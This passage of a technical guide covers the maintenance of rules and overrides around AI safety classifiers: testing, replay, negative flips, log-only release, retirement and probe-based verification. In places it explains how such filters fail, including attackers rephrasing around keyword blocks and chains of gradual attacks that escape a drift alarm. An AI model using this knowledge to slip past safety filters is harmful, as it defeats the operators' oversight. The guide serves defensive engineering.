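| Classifier with the override | Blocks only the threat | Allows both |

The new classifier classifies both messages correctly on its own. With the old override, it releases the threat, which the old classifier and override together would have stopped. Customers would see this failure even though a test of the classifier alone would show an improvement.

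Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem called a "correction cascade". A team has a model for one task and needs one for a slightly different task, so it trains a small second model to correct the first model's output. Every later change to the first model then has to account for the correction. If the team stacks more corrections on top, it may reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse.

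Sculley and colleagues write from experience rather than from an experiment, and the cascades they describe consist of trained models. A written override is easier to deal with because an engineer can read "below 0.9" and see that it depends on the score, but only if the engineer knows the override exists. Sculley and colleagues also warn about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that maintains the model. Overrides that a support team writes for individual customers could easily become undeclared consumers. The operator can prevent this by recording, for each override, which scores or categories it reads and from which version of the classifier.

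A new classifier can also change the effect of overrides that don't use a score. A rule that sends everything in the category "biology" to a weaker model covers different messages if the new classifier draws the boundary of biology differently. A keyword block still matches the same messages, but how much it adds depends on what the classifier already catches. The block on "shoot someone" added 5 correct blocks and 14 wrong ones a day. If the new classifier catches those 5 violations and allows the 14 harmless messages, the rule adds only wrong blocks.

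Moving the threshold can have a similar effect without any retraining. In the earlier example of the poison-control charity, the classifier blocks 60 messages a day and an override allows them all. After a serious incident, the operator lowers the threshold, and the classifier would now block 90 of the charity's messages a day. The override allows all 90, so the emergency measure has no effect on this account, although the person who approved the override had only considered messages like the original 60.

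As one remedy, Sculley and colleagues suggest teaching the correction to the original model by giving it the information that distinguishes the cases. For the film companies, the operator could add the account type to the classifier's input, retrain the classifier on examples from film production, and then delete R2. This takes as long as any other retraining, so it doesn't replace the emergency rule. The operator could also keep a frozen copy of the old classifier for the rules that depend on it until someone has checked them against the new one. It would then have to run two classifiers, and the frozen one would gradually fall out of date.

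Retraining can also make a rule's mistakes permanent. Sculley and colleagues point out that a model may influence its own future training data. If the operator uses blocked messages as examples of violations, a keyword block on "shoot" adds photographers' questions to the training set, labelled as harmful. The next classifier may learn to block them itself, in which case deleting the rule won't unblock them. Labels should come from people or a model applying the written policy, never from the dispositions the rules produced.

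### Input filter, model and output filter

The user receives an answer only if the input filter, the model and the output filter all let the exchange through. An allow rule in one filter therefore can't override a block at another stage, even if it overrides blocks within its own filter.

An allow rule on the input filter may therefore achieve less than its author expects. Suppose the input filter wrongly stops 50 questions a day that film companies ask about staged violence, and R2 releases all of them. The model refuses 15, and the output filter blocks 10 of the remaining 35 answers. Only 25 of the 50 users get an answer, but the operator's log for the input filter shows 50 successful corrections. Such overlaps are likely because the violent words that set off one filter may also set off the other and make the model more likely to refuse. The operator should record which stage stopped each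 message and count a false positive as repaired only when the user gets an answer.

The later stages can also limit the damage from a bad allow rule. If R2 lets the film account's threat through and the user wants help wording it, the model may still refuse, so an exemption from the input filter alone is less dangerous than an exemption from every check. But the exemption's safety then depends on the model, and replacing the model with one that refuses less can create a serious gap. A block on the input filter can hide this drop in refusals, because blocked messages never reach the model and their logs don't show whether it would have refused them.

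Al-Shaer and colleagues also studied firewalls in series. They call it "shadowing" when an earlier firewall blocks traffic that a later one permits, and "spurious traffic" when an earlier firewall permits traffic that a later one blocks. Shadowing fits the case of an input filter that stops requests the output filter was supposed to judge. For example, an operator may add an exception for film scripts to the output filter and find that the input filter still blocks requests to write them.

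The second idea fits AI filters less well. In firewalls, spurious traffic counts as an anomaly because unwanted packets travel needlessly through part of the network. An AI service also wastes computing power when it writes an answer that nobody receives, but this is often unavoidable. Two firewalls in series examine the same packet, whereas an output filter examines text that didn't exist when the input filter made its decision. A harmless-looking request can have a harmful answer, so the two filters should sometimes disagree.

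### Chimera's 20,459 rules

Some of the best public evidence on large rule sets comes from retail. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules and What We Can Do About It* (Suganthan, Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes Chimera, a system that Walmart's technology division used to sort millions of products into more than 5,000 types. A product's type determined where it appeared on Walmart's website, so the company wanted at least 92% of the classifications to be correct.

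Trained classifiers alone did not reach 92% precision. After the team added handwritten rules, precision stayed between 92% and 93% over more than 16 million products. In March 2014, Chimera had 20,459 rules, of which 15,058 assigned a type to products whose titles matched a pattern and 5,401 ruled a type out. An analyst could write 30 to 50 simple rules a day, so writing the whole set would take one person roughly 400 to 700 days.

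Suganthan and colleagues make a strong case for such rules. When a classifier makes a mistake, its developers may need several attempts to find and correct the cause, and may have moved to other projects. An analyst who can't program can recognise the pattern in the errors and write a rule the same day. The researchers compare this to a person who predicts most things well but is irrational about shares. A psychologist may eventually cure the problem, but until then friends can ignore the person's predictions about shares. Rules also give the team a clear reason for a decision in a legal dispute, and the team can switch off a bad rule with little effect on the rest of the system.

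This last advantage holds when few rules match the same product. Chimera reduced the risk of conflicts by running all the rules that assign types before any rule that excludes one. Under certain assumptions, the order within each group then makes no difference. This is presumably closer to "block wins" than to Lakera's order, since exclusions run last and can remove a wrong assignment. For example, a rule that labels everything with "ring" in its title as jewellery would mislabel key rings, and an exclusion for "key ring" could correct that.

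Even so, the team struggled to manage its rules. Two analysts might independently write a rule for "jeans" and another for "denim jeans", which is redundant. Merging similar rules shortens the list but makes mistakes harder to trace, because an analyst then has to work out which part of the merged rule caused the error. The 20,459 rules form about 209 million pairs that could overlap, far too many to check by hand. Suganthan and colleagues call the existing ways of managing rules ad hoc and increasingly unmanageable, but they still want companies to use rules.

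The experience with speed, tracing and overlapping rules should carry over to a safety filter, since it depends on how people write and maintain rules. The 92% figure does not carry over. Every product has a type, so Walmart could pay people to check a sample of the results and find plenty of errors, but violations are rare on a chat service. A random sample of 1,000 messages that the invented service's classifier allowed has only about a 2% chance of containing even one missed violation.

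Vendors also have a reason to help the rules work. A jeweller wants customers to find a ring and will usually put the word "ring" in the title. Someone who wants help with a shooting will avoid a blocked word after learning it. Chimera's analysts could cover much of the catalogue by adding the words vendors used, but a safety team that adds the words attackers used last month may find that attackers have already stopped using them.

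## Testing, monitoring and retiring a patch

Once a team has written a rule and chosen its precedence, it should run every reported failure through the complete filter with all other rules switched on. A rule that works in the author's search tool can fail here because an older allow rule matches the same messages or the filter normalises text differently. Even a badly overfitted patch can pass this test, so the team also needs to test cases that nobody reported.

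### Tests that change the wording or the meaning

Someone who has not seen the rule should write new versions of the reported requests. They need only the relevant part of the policy and a description of the failure. A tester who knows that the rule blocks "shoot someone" tends to either use that phrase or avoid it, so their requests don't show how often an ordinary rewording gets through.

Researchers who test language software use two kinds of altered example that suit a patch. An invariance test changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the disposition should stay the same. A contrast set keeps most of the wording but changes the meaning, so the disposition should change. Suppose the original message is "How do I shoot someone without getting caught?", which the filter should block:

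| Test | Altered message | Correct disposition | With a keyword block on "shoot someone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | "How do I shoot my neighbour without getting caught?" | Block | The keyword doesn't match, so the classifier decides |
| Contrast | "How do I shoot someone without getting red-eye?" | Allow | The keyword matches, so the filter blocks it |

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced invariance tests as part of CheckList, a method for testing language models. The tester writes a template with a gap, such as "How do I shoot {person} without getting caught?", and a program fills the gap from a list. Nobody has to label the results, because the test only checks whether the output changes. Swapping place names in tweets to airlines changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment analysis service in 20.8% of cases. In a user study, people with CheckList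 wrote more than twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

CheckList also includes directional tests, where a change to the input should move the result in only one direction. For example, adding a threat to a message should never turn a block into an allow. A filter that allows everything would pass both kinds of test, so the tester should start from messages that the filter already handles correctly.

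For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to test examples, usually ones that changed the correct answer. On ten datasets, models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25%. The researchers call a model consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every example in the set right.

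A keyword block fails every pair in which both messages contain the term, so the pairs are mainly useful for this kind of rule as a list of harmless meanings to look for in real traffic. They are more useful for testing a retrained classifier or a condition written in plain language, since either might get both messages right.

Gardner and colleagues advise people to write the edits without looking at the model's answers, so that the examples don't become too specific to one model. They estimate that a person can write about 1,000 examples in a week, so 60 pairs for a patch should take less than a day. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal mistakes but can't prove there are none.

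### Replaying recorded traffic

Invented examples show which mistakes are possible, but not how often they will affect real users. To find out, the team can run the old filter and the patched one on recorded traffic and list every message whose disposition changed.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well a replay predicts what happens after release. They studied new models rather than filters. They took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next answer, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%.

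The replay still made some large errors. It predicted a misbehaviour called "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the production system, so a team that tests a rule should run it through the same code that handles live messages. The researchers also suspect that predictions are better when they are based on the most recent traffic rather than a longer history.

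A keyword block on inputs is much easier to replay than a new model because it requires only the recorded messages. An allow override takes more work because the old filter stopped the requests that the override would release. The log therefore contains no answers to those requests, and the team has to generate them before it can judge the harm.

People should then read a sample of the messages whose disposition changed, grouped by topic and type of customer, since an average can hide a badly affected group. The first-generation classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions in one general exam collection, but 26% of those in a much harder one. A team that tested only on the easier questions would have missed how often the filter blocked working chemists.

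### Negative flips

Some changed dispositions are improvements and others are new mistakes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a negative flip if the old system got it right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. For *N* inputs:

> negative flip rate = (inputs the old system got right and the new one gets wrong) / *N*

An update can raise average accuracy and still cause many negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different results on 10.4% of the test pictures. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one version with the other introduces new errors on 5.2% of the pictures without changing the accuracy. Even an upgrade from a much older and weaker classifier had a negative flip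 rate of 3%.

Repairing a safety classifier can also make it misclassify messages it previously got right. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned one on 480 examples to repair a failure, then tested it on 1,290 messages held out of the repair. Over five training runs, 4 to 8 of these messages changed from correct to incorrect, and 3 to 8 changed from incorrect to correct.

The two keyword blocks considered earlier for the invented chat service compare as follows:

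| Per day | Block "shoot someone" | Block "shoot" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive flips | 5 | 8 |
| Negative flips | 14 | 375 |
| Negative flip rate | 0.0014% | 0.0375% |
| Share of the patched filter's errors that are negative flips | 1.4% | 27% |

The flip rates look tiny because the service handles a million messages a day. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) proposes the measure in the last row, negative flip impact, which is the number of negative flips divided by the new system's total errors. For a filter that blocks "shoot", the patch introduced more than a quarter of the errors.

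A team can also train a new classifier to avoid negative flips. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on inputs the old model got right. This cut the negative flip rate on one image collection from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. For a safety classifier, the team should use the current policy to decide which of the old model's outputs were right, or the new version will preserve decisions the operator no longer wants.

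### Rules that never fire

To find rules that do nothing, the team can remove each one from a copy of the filter and rerun the tests. If no result changes, the rule is redundant, another rule shadows it, or the tests don't cover it. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, applied this check to an automated observer that looks for made-up content in the output of Wu's own AI system. Each detection rule had to catch a known failure that the observer would otherwise miss, and Wu treated a rule as dead code if removing it made no difference.

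Passing this check doesn't show that a rule works on anything new. Wu's rules caught all six known failures in the test set but none of four new patterns. They raised no false alarms on four harmless examples, but four is far too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

### How many clean messages are enough?

The earlier calculation for a rule that catches every test prompt also works for a rule that blocks none of *n* randomly chosen harmless messages. If the rule would block a share *p* of all harmless messages, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% again gives the highest *p* compatible with the result:

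> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) almost equals −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed that an operation was safe because none of their patients had suffered a complication.

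A rule that blocks none of 3,000 harmless test messages may still block 0.1% of harmless messages in use. The invented service receives almost a million harmless messages a day, so the rule would wrongly block about 1,000 of them, as many as the classifier already does. To rule out more than about 100 wrong blocks a day, the team needs to test the rule on 30,000 harmless messages and find that it blocks none. Ruling out more than 14 a day, the actual number for "shoot someone", takes over 200,000.

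Small samples can easily make a bad rule look good. The block on "shoot" would stop 375 harmless messages a day, but there is about a one-in-three chance that a random sample of 3,000 messages contains none of them.

Nearly all the traffic that the classifier allows is harmless, so the team can run the rule on 30,000 allowed messages and read only those the rule would block. If one of those blocks is wrong, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs about 47,000 messages to rule out the same 100 wrong blocks a day.

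A search of the whole log gives the number of wrong blocks for a keyword directly, so the rule of three is more useful for conditions that a model has to judge, where running the model on every recorded message may be too expensive.

The formula also assumes that the sample resembles future traffic and that reviewers recognise wrong blocks. A sample of 30,000 messages from one quiet Sunday would include few questions from film crews at work, and 30,000 copies of one customer's template would be little better than a single message. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

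A team with many rules should test the whole list at once. Suppose it tests each of 50 rules on 30,000 harmless messages and finds no wrong blocks. Adding up the 50 limits gives 5,000 wrong blocks a day, which is probably far too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level intends. If all 50 rules run on the same 30,000 messages and none blocks anything, the limit for the whole list is about 100 a day. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), a system that writes rules for detecting malicious network traffic, also tests its rules together. It checks that each rule fires on the recording of the attack it came from, then runs the full set on recordings of harmless programs and counts how many trigger at least one alert.

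### Log-only mode and staged release

In log-only mode, also called shadow mode, a rule runs on live traffic and its intended actions are logged but not carried out. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow mode as the usual first step in deploying a new model.

Wu's observer shows why this step is worth taking, because its first run in production revealed a systematic false positive that earlier tests had missed. Wu fixed it and ran the observer in log-only mode for another 26 days. Before reading the data from this period, Wu wrote down the conditions for letting the observer's verdicts affect quality scores and trigger alerts. Without conditions set in advance, a team that wants its rule to succeed can find reasons to accept almost any result.

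Over the next 12 days with alerts switched on, the observer flagged nothing, so Wu reported its precision, which is a share of flagged cases, as undefined. At another point during development, Wu had switched the observer on and it had silently done nothing. No matches can therefore mean that nothing harmful arrived or that the rule isn't working, and an operator can tell which by sending a known test message through the live filter every day. This account comes from one researcher, who also built the system with help from Claude, but readers can learn from the observer's failures even if they don't trust it.

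Running the block on "shoot someone" in log-only mode for a week would let through 35 violations that the rule could have stopped. If a rule depends only on the text, replaying last month's traffic gives most of the same information within hours. If the failure is dangerous, the team can replay the traffic, run the rule in log-only mode just long enough to confirm that it works in production, and then switch it on.

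After log-only mode, the team enforces the rule for a small share of users, a step called a canary release. It should select accounts rather than individual messages, because otherwise a blocked user could resend the same message and get an answer by luck. With 5% of accounts, the block on "shoot someone" would stop only about one additional message a day, too few to measure its precision. The team can still check that the notice to users, the records and the off switch work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise puts full deployment last, after the team has tested monitoring and rollback.

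Rollback should have a numeric threshold that the person on duty can act on without calling a meeting. The replay for "shoot someone" predicted 24 matches a day and about three wrong new blocks for each correct one. The team could return the rule to log-only mode if it matches more than 72 times in a day, or if reviewers find more than four wrong new blocks for each correct one over a week.

### What to count after release

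| Count | What it helps to find | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | A broken rule, or one that suddenly catches much more | One person who tries five times produces five matches |
| Appeals | Examples of wrong blocks | Most people may not bother to appeal |
| Overturned blocks | Confirmed mistakes | Reviewers see only the blocks that somebody contested |
| Matches the classifier would have blocked anyway | A rule that the operator may no longer need | The total mixes violations with harmless messages |

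People change their behaviour after a block, which distorts all these counts. Suppose the rule wrongly blocks 14 people a day, of whom nine rephrase their question, four leave and one appeals. If the operator grants the appeal, its records show one mistake a day instead of 14. Medicine has a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

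Rephrasing also makes the rule look better over time. After a few months, regular users may have learned to write "photograph someone" instead of "shoot someone", so the number of matches falls even though they still have to avoid the phrase. Attackers also learn to rephrase, so if violations with "shoot someone" fall from nine a day to three, the people who sent the other six may have given up or found a wording that works.

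The operator can correct for this by having people review a random sample of blocks, including those that nobody appealed. It can also check the next few messages from each blocked account to see whether the user rephrased the question and got an answer. It can estimate how many people leave because of a block by comparing the return rates of blocked users and similar users whose messages matched the rule in log-only mode. For mild harms, the operator can permanently keep a small random group of accounts in log-only mode, which also shows what people write when the rule isn't influencing them. It shouldn't do this for dangerous requests, because any violations the classifier misses in that group will get through.

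The share of matches that the classifier would have blocked anyway can be misleading. For "shoot someone" it is 5 out of 24, or 21%. If a retrained classifier caught all nine violations and allowed all 15 harmless messages, the share would rise only to 9 out of 24, or 38%. The rule would still seem to contribute most of the blocks, but all 15 blocks it added would be mistakes. The operator should count how many *violations* only the rule stops, and consider retiring the rule when that number approaches zero.

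### Retiring the rule

Every temporary rule needs an expiry date, and the team should decide in advance what happens on that date. If the rule switches off, a dangerous failure may return without anyone noticing. If the system only sends a reminder, the rule may stay for years, as the block on "gorilla" did in Google Photos. A reasonable compromise is for expired rules against mild harms to switch automatically to log-only mode, while those against serious harms stay on and the system alerts the owner's manager. To renew a rule, the owner should have to supply a new count of its correct and incorrect blocks.

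A patch's owner should be a role, such as the engineer responsible for violence policies, because a named person may leave before the patch expires. A permanent rule, such as a block on a leaked password, needs a review date instead of an expiry date.

Even after Lakera has updated its models, a customer should check that the new version handles its own cases before deleting an override. For any retrained classifier, the team can proceed as follows:

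1. **Test the classifier without the rule.** Use the original reports, variants that nobody used in training, and harmless messages with similar wording.
2. **Compare them on live traffic.** Leave the rule on and record what the classifier would have done with each match. Have people label the matches.
3. **Switch the rule to log-only mode.** Watch for violations that the rule matches and the classifier allows. Check whether another override now applies to the same messages.
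4. **Delete the rule but keep its tests.** Run them again after every later retraining, because a negative flip can bring the old failure back.

The rule of three also applies here. If people still send nine violating requests a day that contain "shoot someone", 30 days provide 270 examples. A classifier that catches all 270 probably misses at most 1.1% of such requests, or about one every ten days. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a single missed request could do.

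The team must not use the rule's own decisions as labels in these tests or in training. A classifier that has learned to copy the rule would score 24 out of 24 on a day's matches and seem ready to replace it, but it would still block the same 15 harmless messages. A system can also contaminate its evidence by accident, as Wu's observer did with its own evidence file.

### Regime-conditional verification

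Sandoval and Topcu tested a way to automate much of this maintenance. Their method, regime-conditional verification, estimates whether each verdict of a safety classifier agrees with the operator's written policy. It uses two small linear probes that read the classifier's internal state, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones. The probes learn from examples that a judge labelled under the policy. If a probe gives a verdict less than a 50% chance of being correct, the system reverses the verdict.

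This works like a disposition override whose condition is "the classifier is probably wrong". It increased agreement with the policy in all six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets, and caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe messages the classifiers had missed. Separate probes for the two verdicts gave better agreement than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

The share of harmless messages blocked fell in three of the six combinations and rose in the other three. For the Beaver classifier, it rose from 1.8% to 8.8% on one dataset. On the invented service, that increase would mean about 70,000 more wrong blocks a day. The real increase would probably be smaller, because ordinary chat traffic contains fewer borderline messages than these datasets. An operator would still have to measure it before using the method.

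The same probes can reveal when traffic changes. The system counts verdicts that look doubtful and raises an alarm when they stay above their usual level. It then starts this maintenance loop:

1. The operator labels 300 recent messages and uses them to update the probes.
2. It tests the update on 300 other labelled messages. The update passes if recall is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the change, and the share of harmless messages blocked is at most 5 points above.
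3. If the update fails, the operator labels another 300 messages and tries again, up to four attempts in all.
4. If none of the attempts passes, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes of changing traffic by gradually adding one of ten kinds of harm that were absent from the probes' training data. Updating the probes was enough in 79 episodes. In the other 21, none of the four attempts passed, so the loop marked the episode for fine-tuning. The median episode took 600 labels, and none took more than 1,500. When the operator could label every message in the dataset, 87 episodes passed.

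Of the 79 updates that passed the test, only 44 raised recall, while 27 left it unchanged and 8 lowered it. The median gain was 1.4 points. The test set had only 300 messages, so each recall figure had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted drop. In the one episode that the researchers took as far as fine-tuning, the updated probes failed on this small set but passed on a larger set of 2,820 messages, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

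The alarm would probably miss most of the failures that lead to patches. It detected every simulated attack, but by then the new kind of harm made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. On the invented service, that would be 115,000 messages a day, compared with the 20 violations the classifier misses. The alarm might go off at a lower share if the harm increased more slowly, but nothing in the study suggests it could detect 20 messages in a million. The system also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A simpler monitor of the classifier's scores raised none and also detected every attack, though slightly later.

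Repeated repairs can also make new attacks harder to detect, because after each successful repair the system treats the new mix of traffic as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five chains of attacks, and two ended when a new attack didn't trigger an alarm. In one of them, over half of the traffic the system counted as normal already came from earlier attacks.

The study used English datasets of single-exchange conversations and ran the complete loop on only one classifier. All the changes in traffic were artificial, and the labels came from a language model that agreed with the datasets' human labels about 92% of the time on one dataset and 93% on the other. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal state, which customers who rent a classifier usually don't have. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes an alternative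 that compares the deployed classifier with a second one and raises an alarm when the two keep disagreeing more than they do on harmless traffic.

For now, this method looks more useful for keeping a classifier consistent with a policy as traffic changes than for replacing emergency rules. An operator with one report of a dangerous failure doesn't have 600 labelled messages, and that failure may never set off the alarm.

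### A checklist for judging another team's patch

| Ask the team for | Doubt the patch if |
|---|---|
| The reported failures and the part of the policy they violate | The filter did what the policy says, and the team really wants a different policy |
| The exact rule, its disposition and its place in the order of precedence | The team tested the rule alone, without the rest of the filter |
| Results on variants by someone who had not seen the rule | The only test cases are the original reports |
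| Harmless messages that contain the same words | The team can't name any harmless use of a common word |
| The number of correct and wrong new blocks in a replay of recent traffic | The team gives only an average, or counts violations that the classifier already caught |
| The sample size behind any claim of "no false positives" | Three divided by the sample size, times the daily traffic, gives more wrong blocks than the operator would accept |
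| For an allow rule, the most harmful message it could release | An attacker could meet the condition by copying a phrase or stealing a key |
| The rollback condition and a record of a test of the off switch | The team will "keep an eye on it" |
| A random sample of blocks that people have reviewed since release | The team relies on the number of appeals |
| The number of violations that only this rule stops | The classifier doesn't run on messages that match the rule |
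| The owner, the expiry date and the test for retirement | The rule will stay "until the classifier improves" |
| The source of the labels for the next classifier | The labels come from messages that the rule blocked |
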